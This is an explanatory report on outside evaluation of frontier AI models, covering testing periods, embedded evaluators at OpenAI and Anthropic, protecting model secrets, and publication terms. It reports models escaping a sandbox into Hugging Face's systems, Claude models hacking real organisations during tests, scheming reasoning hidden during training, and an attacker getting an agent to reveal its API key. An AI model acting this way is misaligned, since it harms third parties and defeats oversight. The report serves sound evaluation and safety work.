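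OpenAI gave the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. OpenAI says this feedback changed the final fine-tuning process. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Keeping such a record is good practice for any outside review, because readers can see what the reviewers influenced and judge the developer's reasons.

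The main weakness is that reviewers can examine only the experiments that the developer chose to run. They may notice that a dataset is too small or that training stopped too early, but they can't be sure that another method would have produced a more dangerous model unless they try it. For gpt-oss, other researchers could repeat the work once the weights were public, but by then OpenAI could no longer recall the model. A developer can strengthen a review by letting reviewers choose some experiments to repeat, so that they don't rely entirely on the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of check in their second assurance level.

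Reviewers can also examine a developer's whole argument about risk. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version from 3 March, and published an account of how its two reviews differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version's content.

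The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised. Only 16 employees took part, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic relied on the survey because the model already scored near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so these tests could no longer show that the model's abilities were limited. METR could compare the survey with its own time-horizon estimates and early results from MirrorCode, another capability test. A reviewer without independent evidence could have criticised the survey but would have had less basis for judging whether its conclusion was true.

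In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to reviews inside the company. Transluce planned to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well those evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a review could reveal a faulty test that OpenAI had used on several models, which an evaluator testing only one of them might miss.

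Apollo Research agreed to a broader pilot at OpenAI, which also covers training and internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. The team will ask whether OpenAI's evaluations can bring out such behaviour and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. An evaluator could study parts of both questions through an API. The team will also ask whether training rewards the behaviour and whether it occurs during internal use. For these questions, Apollo needs evidence from OpenAI's training runs and internal systems, and its access to them is subject to limits agreed with the company.

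## Choosing when access starts and how long it lasts

Evaluators need enough time to run their tests, and they need to start early enough for someone to act on the results. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but most documented pre-release tests have been shorter. Apollo Research and others argue that even a long test comes too late for some serious risks if it starts just before release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI responded by agreeing to let evaluators work inside their companies.

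### Documented testing periods

miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. These are some of the cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from 10 July |
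| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

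These figures may not be typical, because many developers never say how long outside testing lasted. They also measure slightly different things. For instance, AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch but had less than a week to evaluate it. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days is three weeks.

METR had the longest testing period in the table, for GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint four weeks (20 business days) before the release, but it is unclear whether it kept access until then. Six months later, AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

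In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked developers to report the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks, which fits the figures for o3. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks but would not name its evaluators, so nobody else can confirm it. xAI said it had not commissioned any outside testing for the model in question.

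An evaluator that runs a finished set of biology questions can do useful work in eight days, while one that has to invent an experiment may need months. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo Research, METR and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

### What an evaluator does each week

An evaluator with four weeks might use them roughly like this:

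- **Week 1: setting up.** The team connects the model to its own test software, fixes whatever breaks and runs a few quick tests. A very low score at this stage may only mean that a tool isn't working.
- **Week 2: elicitation.** The team looks for the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance out of the model. It also designs new experiments for anything odd that turned up in the first week.
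- **Week 3: the main tests.** The team runs its full set of tasks and reads transcripts to look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised a test.
- **Week 4: follow-up.** The team repeats doubtful results, tries the newest checkpoint, discusses its findings with the developer and writes its report.

METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August, about three weeks after it received the first checkpoint and six days before the launch. OpenAI could have corrected the system card or tightened a filter in that time, but it probably could not have retrained the model and tested it again. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model anyway. A developer that wants to act on the results should therefore start access early enough for the evaluator to report, and for repairs to be made, before the release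 decision.

When time is short, evaluators still have to set up the model and run their main tests, so they mostly cut elicitation, new experiments and follow-up. Less elicitation tends to make a model look less capable than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected o3 and o4-mini could score higher with more elicitation. A hurried test can therefore miss dangerous capabilities, and a low score from one is weak evidence that the model lacks them.

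Apollo Research ran out of time for new experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This was more honest than publishing a reassuring result from a few days' work, but it meant that Anthropic had no verdict from Apollo when it released the model.

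Extra staff can make up for some of the lost time. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, though as OpenAI's largest investor it was not an independent evaluator. A large team can read more transcripts in a week than a small one. But it can't run the tests properly until someone has got the model working, and it can't analyse the results until the tests have run.

An evaluator can also save time by building on its previous work. In its GPT-5 report, METR assessed the model and considered whether modest further development could create new risks. It concluded that similar models were unlikely to be dangerous by automating AI research or by copying themselves and surviving outside human control. Three months later, in a two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could just check whether the new model was the kind of modest improvement it had already considered.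 It decided that it was, partly because it knew of no important changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or surroundings. This approach suits developers that release models every few months, but it works only if they tell the evaluator what they have changed.

### When the tested version is not the released one

An evaluator who starts earlier gets more time but usually has to test a less finished model. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training may then add abilities, so that the early test understates the danger, or it may remove bad behaviour, as Anthropic said had happened with Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's test.

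Developers can reduce this problem by giving evaluators more than one version. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for o3 it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. With two versions, an evaluator can do the slow work of setup and elicitation on the first, then repeat part of the testing on the second.

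The repeat test has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose a model solves about half of 100 tasks, and the evaluator gives the same number of tasks to the final version. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single set, or about 7 points. The scores would have to differ by about 14 points before the evaluator could be 95% confident that the model had changed. With 400 tasks, a difference of about 7 points would be enough. Using the same tasks both times usually reduces the noise, but a repeat test of 20 or 30 tasks will still detect only a large change.

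A system card should identify the version each evaluator tested, describe any later training, and include whether anyone repeated the tests afterwards. A statement such as "External experts tested the model before release" omits all of this.

A limited launch gives evaluators another chance to test the version that people will use. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 organisations approved by the US government, which had asked for the limit. OpenAI continued to test its safeguards during this preview. If testers find a fault during a preview, far fewer people have the model than after a general launch. But OpenAI did not disclose which organisations had access, so outsiders could not tell whether any had been given access to evaluate the models independently.

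### Why the final checkpoint can be too late

Even a perfect test of the final checkpoint starts only when the model is almost finished. Apollo Research gives three reasons why such a test isn't enough: some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

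Apollo's main example is a July 2026 incident in which models being tested internally at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Apollo argues that nobody could have caught this by testing a final checkpoint, because it happened much earlier in development.

An evaluator who receives only the final version of a model may also miss warning signs that appeared during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Someone who had tested the model every few weeks could have noticed the signs when they appeared and asked what was causing them.

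A model can change a lot during training. When OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful outputs, the rate at which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An outsider with only the finished model could measure only the second figure. They would need earlier checkpoints to connect the rise to a particular stage of training, and they would need to examine OpenAI's training tasks and rewards to explain it.

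Apollo calls this kind of work a training-run assessment. A developer can begin cautiously by running an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and sharing the results. Later, it can let the evaluator query those checkpoints through an API, and then let the evaluator examine a sample of the training tasks. These tests can run while training continues, so they need not delay the release.

Apollo is right that a test just before release can't prevent an incident that occurs months earlier. But evaluators inside OpenAI might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because they would have had to examine the right test environment before the models got out of it, and OpenAI would have had to act on their warning. Apollo also had an interest in the outcome, since it was already preparing to do this kind of work. OpenAI announced it as an embedded evaluator seven weeks after the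 article appeared.

Early testing doesn't replace a final test. Customers use the released version, and only a test of that version can show the effects of the last stage of training. The final test is also much easier to arrange, because it usually requires only API access.

### How long embedded evaluators stay

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, embedded evaluators need access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents. These three kinds of access support each other, since an evaluator can read a policy, ask the people who apply it whether they follow it, and then check the system itself.

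Embedded assessments grew out of less intrusive reviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The second began after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six in total because they needed two more visits to clarify questions and deal with gaps in earlier drafts of their report. Even then, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

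Fixed visits like these are easy to plan, because both sides know how many staff and desks they need. But nobody knows in advance how long it will take to understand an unfamiliar system, and a firm end date discourages evaluators from following up unexpected findings. The two sides could instead agree on a set of questions and let the work continue until the evaluators have answered them. They would still need a maximum length, or a rule for extensions, in case they disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

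They also have to decide when the next visit will be. If the developer decides each time, it may invite evaluators only when it expects good results. Visits every three months remove that choice but let the developer prepare. Visits after particular events, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, focus effort where it is most needed, but outsiders often won't know about the event unless the developer tells them. Unannounced visits are the hardest for the developer to prepare for, but they are also the hardest to arrange, since evaluators need vetting, equipment and people to talk to.

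A permanent team avoids most of these problems. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment for AI developers because their models, tools and safeguards change so quickly that the results of a single visit soon go out of date. A permanent team can also check whether the company has fixed a fault. But it takes up scarce staff, and people who share an office for months may become reluctant to criticise each other. The paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere should periodically review the team's findings.

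Until there are enough qualified evaluators, a mixture is probably the most realistic choice for most developers. They could schedule regular visits, agree on events that trigger an extra visit, and still have outsiders test each important model before release.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried a regular schedule without a permanent presence in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed each company as a whole and was not tied to the release of any model. It had four steps:

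1. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model or models it had internally, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered a detailed questionnaire and supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
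4. METR wrote a public report, which it published in May.

This arrangement covered models that pre-release testing would have reached later or not at all. METR could also ask four competing companies the same questions, which is hard when testing is timed to each company's launch.

The pilot also shows the limits of a periodic review. METR relied heavily on what the companies told it, and it had access to each company's best models at only one moment. A company could have finished a stronger model the following week. The public report came out about seven weeks after the period it covered, which is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

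METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. It lists a second risk-assessment exercise for August to October 2026, which would start about six months after the first one did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish at least quarterly, so repeating the exercise every six months would be too infrequent by that standard.

### METR's team at Anthropic

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the employee-like access that Dario Amodei promised evaluators in September 2026 would include desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei said the evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

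On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. The company wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools.

Six people with ongoing access can do more than the single employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. They can learn how the company works, follow a model from training to internal use, and start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. They can also compare what Anthropic says before a release with what happens later. On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published its first assessment based on high access to the company.

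"Employee-like" access can have limits, because few employees have access to everything. If Anthropic refuses a request, it should give the evaluators a specific reason, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, and the evaluators should say publicly if the refusal affected their conclusions.

A good evaluation requires more than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Tests are difficult to repeat when only six outsiders can use the systems. Anthropic could help by letting a second organisation repeat METR's most important tests.

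### OpenAI's four assessments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September 2026, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

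On 16 November OpenAI announced its first group of embedded evaluators. It did not give one team broad access, as Anthropic had done with METR. Instead it gave four organisations separate tasks:

| Evaluator | Main subject | Announced arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, in two stages |
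| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

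Much of this goes well beyond testing the final checkpoint. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI promised access to selected unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training, and to researchers who can explain them. METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI chose. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on a separate assessment of its monitoring.

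Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its access to OpenAI's models. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

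Unlike the others, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent check until Goodfire publishes an assessment of a particular claim.

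### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics welcomed the choice of evaluators more than the conditions. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had agreed to credible outside investigations but wrote that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger commitment. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company might be retreating from that commitment.

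Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

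OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims.

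Some of this access is reasonable to limit. Slack messages mix safety discussions with personal information and commercial plans, and an evaluator testing one set of evaluations doesn't need most of them. Narrow tasks may also produce clearer results than a general invitation to look around. But an OpenAI employee doing comparable work would not normally need the company's approval to discuss it with an unfamiliar colleague. By that standard, the November arrangements are not employee-like, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

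The programme could still become what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Transluce will also publish what additional access it requested during the pilot and whether OpenAI agreed, which will give outsiders some evidence of how OpenAI treats requests beyond the original terms.

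## Protecting models and trade secrets during outside testing

An evaluator could leak anything a developer shows them, or an attacker could steal it. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and expect that companies can manage the risk with safeguards from other industries. The right safeguards depend on the kind of access, because each kind exposes different things.

### What a developer can lose

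| What a developer can lose | Access that exposes it | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy of the model outside the developer's servers | Rivals, criminals and foreign governments |
| Details of the architecture | Token probabilities, technical documents | Rivals |
| Training methods | Training records, internal documents, conversations with staff | Rivals |
| Weaknesses in the safeguards | Fine-tuning, safety classifiers, lists of known vulnerabilities | Attackers |
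| Control over a model without safeguards | Any access to a helpful-only version | Attackers |
| The launch date | Any access to an unreleased model | Rivals and investors |
| Know-how from several companies | Work inside more than one developer | Rivals |

Deeper access is not always more dangerous. An evaluator can run white-box tests without holding a copy of the weights if the model stays on the developer's servers. But a helpful-only version is risky even if the evaluator can only send it prompts. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's password could do the same.

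The launch date is probably the easiest secret to give away, because an evaluator may only have to reveal that it is testing something. METR (2026) warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on room-booking displays, and about betting on prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. They should also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because if they denied having access to every model but one, people could guess which one they were testing.

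Know-how is the hardest secret to protect. Some evaluators work with several competing developers. METR, for instance, used the internal models of four competing companies for its Frontier Risk Report. Charnock and colleagues worry that these evaluators could accidentally pass on tacit knowledge, which people pick up without writing it down. For example, an evaluator who asks one company why it hasn't tried a certain method may reveal that another company has.

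Charnock and colleagues also mention that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour by its model becomes public. Developers shouldn't count this as a security risk, since finding such behaviour is one of the purposes of outside testing.

### How token probabilities can reveal a model's size

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who could see a model's token probabilities could work out part of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues cite this result as a risk of grey-box access.

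Just before a language model chooses its next token, it represents the text so far as a list of *d* numbers, *h*. The number *d* is the model's width, which developers often keep secret. The last layer multiplies *h* by a fixed table, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score:

z = Wh

The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, while *d* might be only a few thousand. Each list of scores, *z*, then has 100,000 entries, but it is always a combination of the same *d* columns of *W*. If *d* were 3, you could build the scores for any prompt by adding together multiples of the scores from three suitable prompts. An attacker can therefore find *d* by collecting the scores for many prompts and counting how many of the lists are independent of each other. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *d*.

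Probabilities work almost as well as scores. The logarithm of each probability is the token's score minus the same constant for every token in the list. The attacker can remove the constant by subtracting one token's log probability from all the others.

A rival who knows a model's width can make a reasonable estimate of its total number of parameters from the usual depth of models that wide, though the width alone does not determine the total.

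For a model with a width of 4,000, this method needs the scores of more than 4,000 tokens on each of more than 4,000 prompts, or over 16 million scores. An evaluator who wants to know how likely a model is to answer "yes" needs only one or two per prompt. A developer can therefore return only the probabilities a test requires, cap the total, and watch for anyone who collects far more. A rival would also learn much less from a model's width than from its training methods, so this risk is a weak reason to refuse evaluators token probabilities altogether.

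### Two attacks on METR

In August 2026, METR (2026) published details of that year's two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could get in. An attacker, who had probably been searching through newly registered websites, got an agent to reveal its API key and then set up a way to return to the server.

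Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use enormous numbers of tokens and produce strange errors. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the usage, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data. METR found no evidence that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key, and its security consultant, Calif, checked this finding.

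In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want to make money, possibly by getting access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords, and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords.

Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results through a feature on one of its public websites. The database was not supposed to contain anything from sensitive models, but some of their outputs had been included by mistake. METR took the feature offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually reported the problem, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same feature in passing, but METR saw no sign they had discovered the flaw or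 reached any private data.

These incidents show that people target evaluators, at least to use models for free. They are weaker evidence that anyone is attacking evaluators to steal a particular developer's secrets. They also show that a good security policy can leave some systems uncovered. In February, METR described strict controls on its own computers, including a list of approved applications, but the March attack took place on a server outside those controls.

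METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford this. Developers that set strict security requirements should consider helping evaluators meet them, for example by lending equipment, because otherwise only a few well-funded organisations will qualify.

### When a test harms other people

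Outside testing can also harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator. To measure hacking ability, testers often set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. If the practice system is connected to the internet, the model may attack a real organisation instead.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured third-party environment gave them access to it. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found the three incidents in six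 of them, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic identified the incidents only when it went back through the records.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had run these models without their cyber safeguards to evaluate them. AISI had done the same in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had chosen to give the model internet access, so no misconfiguration was involved. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone.

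Telling a model that it is offline is not enough. Testers should block all outgoing connections by default, try to escape the environment themselves before putting a model in it, and watch network traffic during the test. They should also agree with the developer on who can stop a run and who will notify any victims if something goes wrong. Blocking connections makes tests less realistic. An offline test can't measure how well a model uses the internet, and an artificial copy of the web may make the test easier for the model to recognise. When a test does need the real internet, someone has to watch it live.

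### What each safeguard can do

The best way to protect the weights is never to hand them over, and structured access makes this possible even for some grey-box and white-box tests. But the developer has to build and maintain the controlled interface, and the evaluator can run only the experiments the interface supports. Structured access also offers little protection if someone steals the evaluator's login, because the thief can then do everything the evaluator could.

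To protect documents and internal systems, developers can have evaluators work on company hardware, as METR's team does at Anthropic. This can keep sensitive files off the evaluators' own systems, which hackers may already be probing, but evaluators can still remember what they read. Other industries add background checks, escorts and supervised reading rooms. Working on company hardware may require evaluators to travel and do without some of their usual tools, and it lets the company see more easily what they are investigating.

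Accounts that expire automatically guard against forgotten passwords and people who have left the project. Developers can also limit each account to what its user needs. Both measures can interrupt the work. A long agent run may fail when a key expires, and an evaluator who finds something unexpected may wait days for permission to investigate. Expiry might not have stopped the March attack on METR, because the attacker could return to the server and could probably have copied a replacement key. A daily spending limit would have helped more, since the theft averaged nearly $29,000 a day.

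Logs record who connected to a system and what they did there. They can discourage misuse and help investigators afterwards, but they prevent little unless someone reads them in time. They also create a risk for the evaluator, because a company that records every prompt has a copy of the evaluator's secret test questions and could train its next model to answer them. The company can agree not to keep the prompts, but then it has less evidence after a leak. A reasonable compromise would be to store the logs where only security staff can open them, and only after an incident.

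Secure enclaves could protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs an agreed program on private data. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, and only the agreed results come out. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Both sides must approve the program in advance, so the evaluator can't easily improvise. The results may also reveal some private information.

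Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Evaluators would learn more from a summary than from a refusal, but they would struggle to know what it had left out. If the developer used its own model to write the summary, that model might even be the one under investigation.

Confidentiality agreements give evaluators a legal reason to keep quiet about what they learn, which matters most for know-how. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of an evaluator's team see some information, on site and under a restrictive agreement. To protect independence, they also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The delay would also give a company's secrets time to go out of date. Confidentiality agreements take time to negotiate, and broad ones can prevent evaluators from publishing important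 findings. The agreements also don't deter hackers, and a developer may find it very hard to prove where a rival got an idea.

Evaluators can reduce the risk further by limiting what their own staff know. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, which limits what one careless person can reveal but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work.

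The developer's staff must set up most of these safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who know how may not have time. They recommend a dedicated liaison for each evaluation, and shared standards so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating. Neither idea is new, since companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

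### Rivals and attackers want different things

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These two kinds of information call for different treatment, though developers often describe both as confidential.

A way around a safeguard is dangerous to the public until the developer fixes it, so very few people should know about it, even among evaluators. Developers can share many commercial secrets with evaluators quite safely, however, as long as the evaluators can keep them from rivals. A launch date is of little use to a criminal and is secret only until the launch. Training methods can stay valuable for longer, but an evaluator who doesn't build models has no direct use for them.

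Some information belongs in both categories, such as the weights, which both rivals and attackers would want. Anthropic also told METR that its redactions to the November assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, but someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI might also consider it a safety measure.

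A developer that refuses a request for access should say whether it is worried about rivals or attackers, and how long it expects the concern to last. The evaluator can then propose a suitable safeguard, such as assigning staff who have no other clients if the concern is rivals, or working on the developer's hardware if it is attackers. A developer that answers only "security" makes this impossible, and may be using public safety to justify a commercial decision. The same is true of a company that cites secrecy as its reason for not describing an update.

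### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A developer's employees also have to know what they may tell evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team in autumn 2026 shows how serious the consequences can be when they don't.

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal broke the story that three OpenAI safety researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

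Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to review the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. On 8 October they published a four-page letter, and each gave an account of the dismissals online. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) report what they said:

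- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

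The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI disputed their version. It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

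Without those details, outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard are quite different, so the three cases may not share a single explanation. OpenAI is entitled to enforce its rules on confidential information, and its silence may partly protect the people involved. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for answering an evaluator's questions, they will answer fewer of them. The evaluator may then miss problems that no document mentions.

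A developer can reduce this risk by giving the staff who deal with the evaluator a written list of what they may share, and by naming a manager who can quickly settle doubtful cases. It should give the evaluator the same list, so that both sides can check what an employee had permission to say if a dispute arises.

OpenAI kept working with METR, which it named as an embedded evaluator in November. The researchers' fear of narrower access is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not said whether the dismissals were related to its limits on Apollo's conversations with employees.

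## Agreeing what evaluators may publish

Before seeing a developer's confidential information, evaluators usually sign a contract to protect it. That contract also determines how much the public will learn from the evaluation. When METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude, for instance, it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By late 2026 evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their conclusions, though the companies could still remove much of the evidence.

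Six kinds of term matter most:

- A confidentiality clause defines what the evaluator must keep secret, and for how long.
- Prior review lets the developer read a draft and comment on it, while the evaluator decides what to change.
- Approval goes further, because the evaluator can't publish until the developer agrees.
- A redaction right lets the developer remove particular information without stopping the rest of the report.
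- A delay gives the developer time, for example to fix a fault before attackers can read about it.
- A right to disclose redactions lets the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and whether it mattered.

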